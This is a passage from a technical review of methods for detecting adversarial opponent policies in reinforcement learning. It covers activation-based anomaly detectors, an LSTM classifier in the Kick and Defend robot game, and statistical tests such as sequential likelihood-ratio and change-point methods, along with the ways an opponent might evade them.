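In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the nearest direct test of a complete activation detector, using agents that play Atari video games. They took activations from the layer just before the output, compressed them to 50 numbers, and fitted one Gaussian for each action the agent could choose. The detector flags a screen if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian exceeds a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal screens. A second, robust version fits each Gaussian to the most tightly grouped part of the data, so that stray points have less influence.

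Half of the test screens were abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Game | Abnormal screens | Accuracy, standard version | Accuracy, robust version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | Pixels altered to mislead the agent | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Breakout | Screens from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Asterix | Screens from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
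| Enduro | Screens from Fishing Derby | 78.4% | 95.9% |

The third row is the most worrying because neither version of the detector did better than chance, even though the agent was looking at a different game. A network can respond to a very strange input with activations that look normal, so an activation score may miss things that would be obvious from the screen.

The robust version scored the same 95.9% on five of the six kinds of abnormal screen in Enduro, probably because it caught every abnormal screen of these kinds and made errors only on normal screens. That would put its false alarm rate at about 8%, above the intended 5%.

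More recent work applies similar scores to robots. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures Mahalanobis distances in the last layer of policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) fits a Gaussian mixture to the internal states of a humanoid robot's policy, much as Gleave and colleagues did. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) look for mismatches in the predictions that agents learn to make about their environment. None of these methods targets an opponent trained to exploit the agent.

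*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) comes closer, with tests that include two-player robot games from the same collection as You Shall Not Pass. Its victims contain a backdoor, which means someone has trained them to fail when the opponent makes certain movements. The detector has no access to the victim's activations. It models the victim's normal observations and actions and flags steps where the model is uncertain. It reached an average AUROC of 0.859 against these opponents. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the normal and abnormal scores followed bell curves with equal spread, catching 90% of the abnormal steps would mean flagging about 40% of the normal ones, so a practical alarm would have to pool many steps.

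The most thoroughly tested recent detector doesn't use activations either. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six environments, including simulated ants and humanoids, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their detector learns how the state normally changes after each action and flags changes that don't fit. It reached an AUROC of 0.958 on faults such as corrupted sensors and altered physics. Averaging the score over 20 steps accounted for 0.040 of that on medium-severity faults.

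Mittag and colleagues also found that eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect faults in runs that contained none. Scores tend to drift during an episode, so a detector can seem to work because the fault comes late. They removed this effect by comparing each faulty run with a clean run at the same time step. In their earlier benchmark, the same correction cut one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. The 2019 averages have no such control, and games against an adversary may well divide their time between phases differently from normal games.

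Even this detector flagged 12.8% of normal time steps when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. Those rates are for detecting faults at single time steps, and nobody knows what they would be for detecting adversarial opponents. If they were the same, and one opponent in a hundred were adversarial, the detector would raise about five times as many false alarms as it could without making masking counterproductive in You Shall Not Pass.

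## A classifier that triggers masking during a penalty shootout

Gleave and colleagues showed that adversaries produce unusual activations on average, but they didn't test whether a detector could recognise an adversary early enough in a game to help. *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023) tested this in Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots. The detector is a *supervised classifier*, a model trained on examples labelled adversarial or normal. When it classifies the goalie as adversarial, the kicker switches to masking for the rest of the game.

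### The recorded games

The study reused robots that earlier researchers had trained and released: three kickers, three normal goalies and the three adversarial goalies from the 2019 experiments. Every kicker played 500 games against every goalie, for a total of 4,500 games against each type of goalie. At each time step, the researchers recorded the kicker's observation, a list of 384 numbers, and its 128 activations. They trained separate classifiers on the observations and the activations to see which worked better.

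Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial goalie against one particular kicker, so only three of the nine adversarial pairings match a goalie with the kicker it learned to beat. In the other six, the goalie faces a kicker it never trained against, but the classifier must still label the goalie adversarial.

### Why one time step is not enough

Caulfield Curley and colleagues first tried to classify the goalie from the activations at a single time step. They tuned four standard methods, with these results:

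| Method | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 71.1% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Logistic regression | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 56.9% | 56.8% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best, but it fit its training data almost perfectly and was much less accurate on new steps. The other three methods are weaker than their scores suggest, because if the researchers used every step, a classifier that labelled every step "adversarial" would be right about 62% of the time. Games lasted 296 steps on average against adversarial goalies and 184 against normal ones, so about 62% of the recorded steps came from adversarial games.

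Adversaries shift the kicker's activations on average, but the activations at single steps overlap heavily with those against normal opponents. One likely reason is that all goalies look alike at the start of a game, and an adversarial goalie passes through some ordinary poses as it drops to the floor. The random forest also misclassified many normal steps as adversarial, so a kicker that relied on it would often have ignored a normal goalie.

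Combining weak evidence from many steps can make a classifier more accurate. If it were right 71% of the time at each step and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 35 steps would be right more than 99% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because the robots barely move between steps, so a vote would gain less. But a sequence also contains information that no single step has, such as how the goalie is moving.

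To use the sequence, the researchers trained a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which reads its input one step at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. The network had 100 memory units and a single output between 0 (adversarial) and 1 (normal). They trained it on whole games, each with one label, for only ten passes through the data. It correctly classified 98.0% of new games from activations and 98.4% from observations.

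Some of this accuracy may come from the length of the games. The median game lasted 272.5 steps against an adversarial goalie and 171.5 against a normal one, and a network that processes a whole game can use that difference to classify the goalie. The final length isn't available during a game, so the live results matter more.

### The rule for raising an alarm

During a game, the classifier reads everything so far and makes a new prediction $p_t$ at each step. The detector then averages the last 35 predictions:

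$$m_t = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{i=0}^{34} p_{t-i}$$

The detector classifies the goalie as adversarial if $m_t$ falls below a lower threshold and as normal if $m_t$ rises above an upper threshold. The first classification is final. If $m_t$ crosses neither threshold before the game ends, the game counts as undecided.

In the first live tests with activations, the lower threshold was 0.05, so an alarm required the last 35 predictions to add up to less than 1.75. Two confident predictions of "normal" among them were enough to prevent it. This protected against false alarms but made the detector slower.

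The researchers measured a similar trade-off for the upper threshold on 250 test games. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector was right in 244 games, wrong in one and undecided in five. Lowering it to 0.7 made the detector faster, with 163 correct verdicts by 40% of the way through the game instead of 109, but it was wrong in seven games by the end. The extra mistakes came from declaring adversaries normal, because lowering the upper threshold can only add verdicts of "normal". Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut the number of correct verdicts to 194.

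The researchers chose a threshold of 0.8 and reported 97.6% accuracy (244 out of 250). They appear to have used the same games to choose the threshold and measure accuracy, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. Their later tests inside the kicker used new games.

The classifier must also work on unfinished games, although it was trained only on complete ones. Guo and Huang handle this problem in their backdoor detector by inserting the steps seen so far into recorded normal games, so the model always receives a full game. Caulfield Curley and colleagues gave the LSTM the unfinished game as it was, and it performed well.

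### How long detection takes

When the detector correctly identified an adversary, it took 35.9% of the game on average with activations and 30.4% with observations, or roughly 98 and 83 time steps in an adversarial game of median length. Recognising a normal goalie took 64.2% of the game with activations and 35.9% with observations.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues conclude that the adversary has no single "killer blow" and that the kicker usually has time to recover. This seems right for most of the recorded games, but three of the five undecided games in the activation test ended in under 40 steps, which leaves little time for a rule that averages 35 predictions to help. A few games ended after a single step because the kicker fell over immediately, so no detector could have helped.

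### Accuracy during play

The researchers then built the detector into the kickers and ran another 500 games for each of the nine adversarial and nine normal pairings. They adjusted the thresholds again, to 0.15 and 0.95 for observations and to 0.05 and 0.9 for activations.

| Input | Goalie | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Adversarial | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
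| Observations | Normal | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Normal | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

The observation detector raised no false alarms in 4,500 games against normal goalies. If those games were independent samples, its underlying false alarm rate is probably below 0.07%. That estimate applies only to these three kickers playing these three goalies, and the rate could be very different against a fourth goalie.

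Although observations worked better here, the researchers expect activations to be more useful elsewhere. A self-driving car can't measure the angle of every joint in a pedestrian's body, but any agent controlled by a neural network has activations. They also hope that a classifier based on activations will transfer between tasks. This seems optimistic for agents with separately trained networks, because the 42nd unit may not do the same job in each network. A new victim would probably need its own recorded games and classifier.

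To find out which observations mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one observation at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Shuffling any single observation changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The detector therefore doesn't depend on any one joint, although shuffling can understate a joint's importance if other observations carry the same information.

One of the more important observations was the rotation of a right shoulder. The researchers take this to be the goalie's shoulder and suggest that unusual arm movements disrupt the kicker. But the shoulder may well be the kicker's, because only 24 of the 384 numbers a humanoid observes describe its opponent, and most describe its own body. In that case, the classifier may partly be recognising how a kicker moves once an attack has started to work. Detecting the attack could still be useful then,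 but the kicker's play would already have suffered somewhat.

### Adversarial or just clumsy?

Random opponents also produce unusual activations. Caulfield Curley and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell them from adversaries by recording 500 games against a goalie that moved at random and retraining the LSTM with random play as a third category. The retrained LSTM still separated normal goalies from the other two kinds, but the version that used activations was only 68% accurate at telling adversarial goalies from random ones.

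They consider this mistake harmless because random opponents are rare and a masked kicker would probably beat one anyway. The second reason is doubtful, since the masked kickers in the replication of the 2019 experiments rarely scored even against a motionless goalie. Those kickers were masked from the start of the game, though, so masking that starts later might do less harm.

The confusion could also mean that the classifier has learned to recognise bad goalkeeping rather than attacks. If so, it might flag a half-trained or damaged robot that poses no special threat.

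### How much masking helped

After an alarm, the mask showed the kicker the goalie's position from the start of that game. The next table shows how often the kickers beat the adversarial goalies across the nine pairings.

| Kicker's win rate | No defence | Detector using observations | Detector using activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 55.3% | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| Lowest pairing | 24.8% | 58.8% | 63.2% |
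| Highest pairing | 65.2% | 81.4% | 84.8% |

Each average comes from 4,500 games, so the gain of about 17 points is much too large to be sampling error, but the difference between the two detectors could be. No pairing ended up below 58.8%, so the one in which the kicker had won only 24.8% of games improved by at least 34 points.

The average is weaker evidence of protection against attacks. Undefended kickers already won 55.3% of their games, so the adversarial goalies won at most 44.7%, which is within the 30% to 50% range of the random and motionless goalies that Gleave and colleagues tested. Across all nine pairings, the adversarial goalies were on average no more dangerous than untrained ones, probably because most pairings put a goalie against a kicker it hadn't trained against. Separate results for the three matched pairings would be a better test of the defence.

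It is also surprising that masking helped at all, since it made every kicker worse against its own adversary in the replication. There are several possible explanations. Caulfield Curley and colleagues may have avoided the replicators' problem with frozen relative positions. Their kickers also saw normally for about the first third of the game, perhaps long enough to line up the shot. Most of their pairings were also mismatched. They didn't test a kicker that was masked from the first step, which would have helped separate these explanations and shown how much the detector contributed.

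### False alarms when adversaries are rare

The study didn't measure what a false alarm costs in Kick and Defend, but the payoffs of masking in You Shall Not Pass, a gain of 85 points against the adversary and a loss of 31 against a normal opponent, can illustrate the calculation. If 1% of opponents are adversarial, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the defence pays when

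$$\frac{f}{d} < \frac{0.01 \times 85}{0.99 \times 31} \approx 2.8\%$$

With a false alarm rate of 2.6% and a detection rate of 92.4%, the activation detector is almost exactly at this limit. In 10,000 games, it would flag about 92 of the 100 adversaries, and masking against them would save 79 games that the victim would otherwise have lost. It would also flag 257 of the 9,900 normal opponents, and masking against those would lose 80 games that the victim would otherwise have won. Nearly three out of four alarms would be false, even though the detector classifies more than 90% of each kind of opponent correctly.

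If only one opponent in a thousand were adversarial, the same detector would save 8 games and lose about 80. The observation detector does much better. If one opponent in a hundred were adversarial, it would save 77 games and lose none, as long as it never raises a false alarm.

These figures assume that masking takes effect immediately and works as well as it does in You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, the measured gain was only 17 points, which already includes the effect of late and missed detections. With 1% of opponents adversarial, the activation detector would break even only if each false alarm reduced performance by less than about seven points. Kickers in the replication did 22 points worse on average against normal goalies when permanently masked. A mask that comes on partway through a game should do less harm, but nobody has measured how much less.

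### The detector met only familiar opponents

Caulfield Curley and colleagues tested the detector on new games, but with the same six goalies that had supplied the training data. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise those six goalies rather than adversarial play in general, since any habit that the three adversarial goalies share and the three normal ones lack would be enough to separate them.

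A simple check would be to train the classifier on two adversarial goalies and test it on the third, then do the same with the normal goalies. Even this would be a fairly easy test, because all three adversaries were trained the same way. A different method, or the same method used against a retrained victim, can produce a different style of attack, such as the tripping in You Shall Not Pass.

Supervised classification is particularly weak against new opponents, because a classifier learns only a boundary between two sets of examples, and a new opponent could fall on either side of it. Anomaly detectors are better suited to new attacks but worse with unfamiliar normal opponents, so a defender might want to use both.

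The researchers also didn't report how often the defended kickers beat normal goalies, but their detection results allow an estimate. A defended kicker plays exactly like an undefended one until an alarm sounds. The observation detector never raised an alarm against a normal goalie, so it can't have changed the win rate. The activation detector raised one in 2.6% of games, so it can't have lowered the win rate by more than 2.6 percentage points. Both figures apply only to the three normal goalies in the study.

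### Getting past the detector

None of the adversarial goalies had trained against the defended kicker. Judging from the alarm rule, a goalie that did might learn several things.

The most obvious weakness is that the first classification is final. A goalie could play normally until the detector classified it as normal, which takes about 36% of the game on average with observations, and then drop to the floor. The kicker would have no protection for the rest of the game. A defender could fix this by checking for adversarial behaviour until the game ends, but more checks also mean more chances of a false alarm.

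A goalie might also trigger the detector on purpose. It could behave strangely for the first 80 to 100 steps, then move into the path of the ball while the kicker still saw it in its starting position. The goalie would have to recover its balance in time, but the existing adversaries never stand up. A faster attack could avoid detection if it made the kicker fall before the detector had 35 predictions to average.

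Caulfield Curley and colleagues propose training adversaries that are harder to recognise by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a classifier can tell their behaviour from normal play. They don't give a formula, but a simple version would be

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\,(1 - p_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the goalie's usual reward, $p_t$ is the classifier's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary adversarial training. If it is very large, the goalie has little reason to do anything except look normal. The defence would hold up well if every goalie that looked normal enough to pass also won no more often than a normal goalie. Liu and colleagues did find a trade-off between stealth and win rate in robot sumo.

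The researchers expect the penalty to produce something like feinting in sport, which they consider more rational than writhing on the ground. They also suggest training new victims against these stealthier adversaries and repeating the process, so that attackers and defenders improve together.

An attacker could train a goalie to evade the classifier without the penalty. Masking makes the current adversaries lose more often, so a goalie trained against the defended kicker would already get more reward by avoiding detection. But the ordinary reward arrives only at the end of the game, while the penalty would give the goalie feedback at each step on how suspicious it looked. To calculate the penalty, the attacker would need access to the classifier or a good copy. Anyone can download these kickers and goalies, so training a copy would be feasible.

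### Related work on avoiding recognition

In their conference abstract *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley and colleagues call the penalty a natural extension of the study. No one appears to have published a test of the penalty against their classifier, but researchers have since tested a similar penalty for a different purpose.

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, train agents whose actions are hard to predict. After each game, they fit a small decision tree to part of the agent's recorded play and measure how accurately it predicts the agent's actions in another part. If $A$ is that accuracy and $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, the basic form of the agent's final reward is

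$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda A$$

The experiments used two simple games. In one, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while an observer tries to put obstacles in its way. In the other, a "minnow" tries to cross an arena without being caught by a "shark". The agents became harder to predict and still did well at their tasks, though some settings produced agents that prioritized deception too much.

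This penalty would need a change before it could help an adversarial goalie, because making a goalie less predictable can also make it look less normal. A goalie that moves at random is as hard to predict as possible, yet the classifier easily separates it from a normal goalie. The attacker would have to replace the decision tree with a model that distinguishes normal from adversarial play.

Shymanski and Sen (2026), in *SARL*, then tested such agents against an observer that keeps learning. It regularly refits its decision tree to the agent's recent moves and tries to block the move it expects next. The tree's accuracy during training poorly predicted how well the agent coped with this observer. Agents with either a mild penalty or a mild reward for being predictable did better than agents with neither. Strong penalties and rewards both made performance worse, partly because they left little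 reward for the task itself.

If a goalie learned to fool a fixed classifier, the defender might similarly catch it by retraining the classifier on the goalie's games. But a supervised classifier needs labelled examples, so the defender would first have to work out which of its losses resulted from attacks.

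## Testing whether an opponent still behaves as modelled

A behavioural test checks whether an opponent's moves fit an *opponent model*, the agent's estimate of how its opponent chooses actions. If the model describes normal opponents, a poor fit may be a sign of an adversary. Such a test can work without the recorded attacks that the classifier in Kick and Defend needed for training, and without the access to the victim's network that activation detectors need.

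### When every move was possible

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) illustrates the problem with an opponent that has three actions. Before each move, the agent's model gives a probability for each one.

| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Its probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
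| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

The opponent never took an action to which the model assigned probability zero, so the agent can't rule the model out. The whole sequence's low probability of 0.00048 doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong, because even the most likely sequence has a probability of only 0.05. Counting how often the opponent used each action doesn't show whether the model is wrong either, because the model's predictions change at every step.

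Comparing a model with rival models doesn't test whether the opponent still behaves as modelled. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that an agent's beliefs only rank the candidates it started with. Suppose an agent considers two models of a rock-paper-scissors player, one that favours rock and one that favours paper. If the opponent mostly plays scissors but plays paper slightly more often than rock, the agent will eventually become almost certain of the paper model.

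### How the test works

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test gives the opponent's moves a score and asks whether an opponent that followed the model would score similarly. One of their score functions divides the probability of each action taken by the probability of the likeliest action. If $p_\tau(a)$ is the model's prediction for action $a$ at step $\tau$, the score after $t$ steps is

$$z_1 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \frac{p_\tau(a_\tau)}{\max_a p_\tau(a)}$$

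The five moves in the table score 0.47. An opponent that followed the model would average 0.81, and going through all the possible sequences shows that it would score 0.47 or less only about 0.3% of the time. So even five moves can be strong evidence against a model.

Long games have too many sequences to go through, so the test relies on simulation:

1. After each move, the agent draws an action of its own from the model's prediction. This builds up a simulated sequence $\hat{a}$ alongside the real sequence $a$.
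2. It scores both sequences at every step so far and averages the differences. With $K$ score functions, equal weights, and $a^{\tau}$ for the first $\tau$ actions, the test statistic is

$$T(a, \hat{a}) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[z_k(a^{\tau}) - z_k(\hat{a}^{\tau})\big]$$

3. It draws $N$ more sequences from the model and computes the same statistic for each of them against $\hat{a}$. These values show how $T$ varies when the model is right.
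4. It fits a *skew-normal distribution* to the $N$ values. This is a bell curve that can lean to one side, as the values often do early in a game.
5. It divides the height of the curve at the real $T$ by the height of the peak, and rejects the model if the result is below 0.01.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use this ratio in place of a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is correct, but the two aren't equal. For a normal distribution, the ratio falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the peak. This happens only 0.24% of the time, so the test rejects a correct model less often than its nominal 1% level implies. A score can also be suspiciously high. An opponent that always took the most likely action would score 1, but an opponent following the model in the table would be less predictable.

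The experiments used two other scores. One compares the probability of the action the opponent took with the probabilities of actions drawn from the model. The other measures the overlap between how often the opponent used each action and how often the model predicted it.

### Behaviour that never comes up

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, using opponents that followed a random series of action probabilities. The agent had the correct model in half of the interactions and a wrong one in the rest. With 2, 10 or 20 possible actions, the test was right at close to 100% of time steps for most combinations of scores. The frequency score did very badly on its own, because all of these random opponents use each action equally often in the long run. Fifty simulated sequences were enough even with 20 actions, and an update took less than 10 milliseconds.

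These figures don't show that the test is fast enough for a defence. A test that needed 500 steps to reject a wrong model could still be right 95% of the time over 10,000 steps, but a typical game of Kick and Defend lasts fewer than 300 steps.

When opponents reacted to the agent, the test usually accepted correct models but gave mixed results on wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy generated decision trees, neural networks and agents that lead, follow or punish, and paired them up in 78 games with two actions per player. They attribute the mixed results to the test being passive, meaning that it relies on whatever evidence arises and never probes the opponent. For example, a decision tree may have a branch for each of the agent's past actions. If the agent never takes one of those actions, the opponent never uses that branch, and the test cannot detect an error in that part of the model.

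When the agent acted at random instead, the test detected many more wrong models, especially models of decision trees. Wrong models of neural networks remained hard to detect, partly because two different networks can choose actions with almost identical probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) describes a similar effect when an agent's environment changes. The detection delay depends on the agent's own policy, and the policy that detects a change fastest may not collect the most reward.

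In a competitive game, probing means playing moves that may lose points to normal opponents. It may still be necessary, because a branch that hasn't come up yet can hurt the victim later if the opponent can choose when it comes up.

### When both policies are known

A defender with only a model of normal play has to test for any kind of deviation from it, but one who also knows the adversary's policy can test for one specific difference and decide faster. The defender could obtain such a policy by training an adversary against its own victim policy.

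The *sequential likelihood-ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well the two policies predict each move. Let $p_0$ be the normal policy and $p_1$ the adversarial one. The evidence after $t$ steps is

$$L_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \log\frac{p_1(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}{p_0(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}$$

The victim's policy and the rules of the game are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel out. The alarm sounds when $L_t$ reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false alarm probability the defender will accept. Wald's test also has a lower threshold at which it stops and accepts the opponent as normal. A defender should leave out the lower threshold, because an adversary could behave normally until the test stopped and then attack.

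*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains this kind of threshold in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money. On each move, the gambler bets that the opponent is the adversary, at odds that are fair if the opponent is normal. The gambler's money after $t$ moves equals the likelihood ratio $e^{L_t}$. Against a normal opponent, the expected amount therefore stays at one unit, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

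The defender can therefore check after every move without exceeding the false alarm limit. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who keeps checking and stops at the first p-value below 0.01 will reject a correct model much more than 1% of the time. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test produces a new p-value after every move, so its significance level doesn't cap the chance of a false alarm over a whole match.

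### How many steps the test needs

The delay depends on how much the two policies differ. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $p_1$ from $p_0$ is the average evidence per step when the opponent really is the adversary:

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_a p_1(a)\,\log\frac{p_1(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. If each step adds $D$ on average and the alarm sounds at step $\tau$, the expected total is $D$ times the expected value of $\tau$. That total has to be about $\log(1/\alpha)$, so

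$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}$$

*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives this expression as a limit on how quickly a sequential test can decide, so a better statistic wouldn't help much. The approximation ignores overshoot past the threshold, which *Wald-Kernel* (2015) explains is reasonable when each observation adds little evidence compared with the threshold.

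Suppose normal opponents play rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random, and the adversary plays paper 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. Each paper multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8, and each other move by 0.6. The divergence of the adversary's play from normal play is about 0.148, so with a false alarm probability of 1% the test needs about 31 rounds. The next table gives variations of this example.

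| Adversary's share of paper | False alarm probability | Approximate rounds to alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 4 |
| 60% | 1% | 31 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 47 |
| 40% | 1% | 474 |

In the first row the true figure is five rounds, because the ratio triples each round and has to pass 100. Making false alarms ten times rarer increases the delay by only 50%, but an adversary can make it many times longer by playing closer to normal, so disguise is a serious threat to these tests.

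The formula also explains why passive tests can fail. Balsubramani proves an exact version of it for problems where the agent chooses what to sample. The total expected evidence is $\sum_a \mathbb{E}[N_a]\,D_a$, where $N_a$ is the number of times the agent tries action $a$ and $D_a$ is the divergence between the two possible responses to it. If the responses differ only after an action the agent never tries, the total is zero no matter how long the game lasts.

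A defender will rarely know which adversary is coming. Ramdas and colleagues describe splitting the gambler's money among several alternatives. With 100 candidate adversaries and equal stakes, the bet on the right one has to grow 100 times as much as a single bet would. In the example with 60% paper, this raises the delay from 31 rounds to at most about 62, a modest increase for covering so many opponents.

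The test can miss an adversary that isn't on the list. If it is designed to detect an opponent that plays too much paper, one that plays 60% scissors makes the likelihood ratio shrink, even though it is just as far from random play as the paper-heavy opponent. An opponent roughly midway between the two policies may produce no clear trend in the ratio. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) shows that Wald's test can then need more observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size.

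### Opponents that switch during a match

An adversary could also play normally at first to build up evidence in its favour. In the example with 60% paper, each normal round lowers $L_t$ by about 0.145 on average. After 100 such rounds, the test would need roughly 130 rounds of adversarial play, instead of 31, to raise the alarm.

A cumulative sum prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) uses one to detect changes in an agent's environment. The test's worst expected delay is again about $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the divergence, but $\alpha$ is now the false-alarm rate per step rather than the probability of a false alarm during the whole match, so 1% would be far too high for a match of 1,000 rounds. Limiting false alarms to one per 100,000 rounds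 increases the delay in the example to about 78 rounds.

The method in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, called OPS-DeMo, applies a similar idea to an opponent that switches between known policies. It watches actions rather than rewards, which *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as often too noisy for quick, stable detection. For each known policy, OPS-DeMo keeps a running error $R$. If the policy gave probability $p(a)$ to the action taken, the update is

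$$R \leftarrow R + \big(1 - p(a)\big) - \big[\kappa\, e_{\text{follow}} + (1-\kappa)\, e_{\text{other}}\big]$$

Here $e_{\text{follow}} = \sum_a p(a)(1-p(a))$ is the average error of an opponent that follows the policy. For any other opponent, the method assumes an average error of $e_{\text{other}} = (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. The term in square brackets is the decay, which stops $R$ from growing through ordinary randomness. A higher strictness $\kappa$ reduces the decay, so the detector reacts faster but may raise more false alarms.

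OPS-DeMo keeps a running error $R$ for each opponent policy, bounded between zero and a threshold. When the error of the policy it assumes the opponent is using reaches the threshold, it assumes the policy with the lowest error instead, halves that error to avoid switching back too soon, and plays a response trained against the new policy.

The experiment tested OPS-DeMo with a teammate rather than an opponent. Two predators chased two prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and one predator changed its target every 100 steps without telling the other. With OPS-DeMo, the other predator earned a mean reward of 89.97 per episode, compared with 60.14 for an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent saw only the current state and had no memory of its partner's moves, so part of the gain may come from having any opponent model.

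OPS-DeMo has to choose a policy from its list even if none fits, and its developers leave unforeseen opponents to future work. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) presents a method that learns a new response when it meets an unfamiliar strategy, but a single match against an adversary may be too short for that learning. Albrecht and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, in which the agent averages its candidate models, weighted by its current beliefs, and runs their hypothesis test on the result. A rejection indicates that the agent's list of models is inadequate.

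The error formula also misses some deviations. If the assumed policy plays paper 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, with a strictness of 0.9, the decay is about 0.57 per step but each paper adds only 0.4, so an opponent that plays only paper passes as following the policy. If the assumed policy is uniformly random, every action adds exactly as much as the decay removes, and $R$ never changes. Two of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's three scores also fail in this case, because they give every possible sequence a perfect score. Their frequency score would detect too much paper but not an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors.

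### Testing for equilibrium play

Uniformly random play is also the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, so a useful test has to handle it. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) presents a test of whether an opponent is following a given equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried's agent reverses the usual order of a detect-and-fallback defence by starting with the safe equilibrium strategy while it observes the opponent for a fixed number of rounds. It starts exploiting the opponent only if the test rejects equilibrium play, and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy for the rest of the match.

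The test has two parts. A chi-squared test compares the number of times $n_j$ that the opponent chose each action with the number expected from its equilibrium probability $p_j$ over $n$ rounds:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_j \frac{(n_j - n p_j)^2}{n p_j}$$

A runs test then checks whether the choices are independent. A run is a series of the same action, so "rock, rock, paper, scissors" has three. Fifty random rounds with nearly equal frequencies contain about 34 runs on average, and the test rejects independence if there are 27 or fewer, or 42 or more. A player who cycles through the three moves produces 50 runs and fails, even though the frequencies are nearly equal. Each of the two tests uses a 2.5% significance level, so together they reject a true equilibrium player at most about 5% of the time.

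Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. Of these, 195 (39%) failed, whereas about 25 would be expected to fail if everyone had played at random. The runs test caught 178 of the 195, including ten who failed both parts. People used the three moves in reasonable proportions but were bad at choosing them independently.

The 195 rejections are useful for finding weak players to exploit, but they would all be false alarms if the test were used to detect adversaries, because no player in this group was an adversarial policy.

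Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 people were following the equilibrium strategy, but 50 rounds are too few to establish that. The chi-squared part of the test would flag someone who played paper 40% of the time in only about 8% of such matches. This kind of mistake does little harm, because an agent that sticks with equilibrium play only misses a chance to win more. An opponent is more dangerous if it fails the test on purpose, playing badly during the trial rounds and then punishing the agent's attempt to exploit it.

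An opponent can even pass the test while winning every round. Suppose the victim chooses its moves with a random-number generator that the opponent can predict. The victim's moves look random, so the opponent's winning replies look random too, and both parts of the test will usually accept them. Checking the score as well would expose this opponent quickly. Neither Ganzfried nor the developers of the other behavioural tests trained an opponent to evade their tests.

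### Strong newcomers and adversaries

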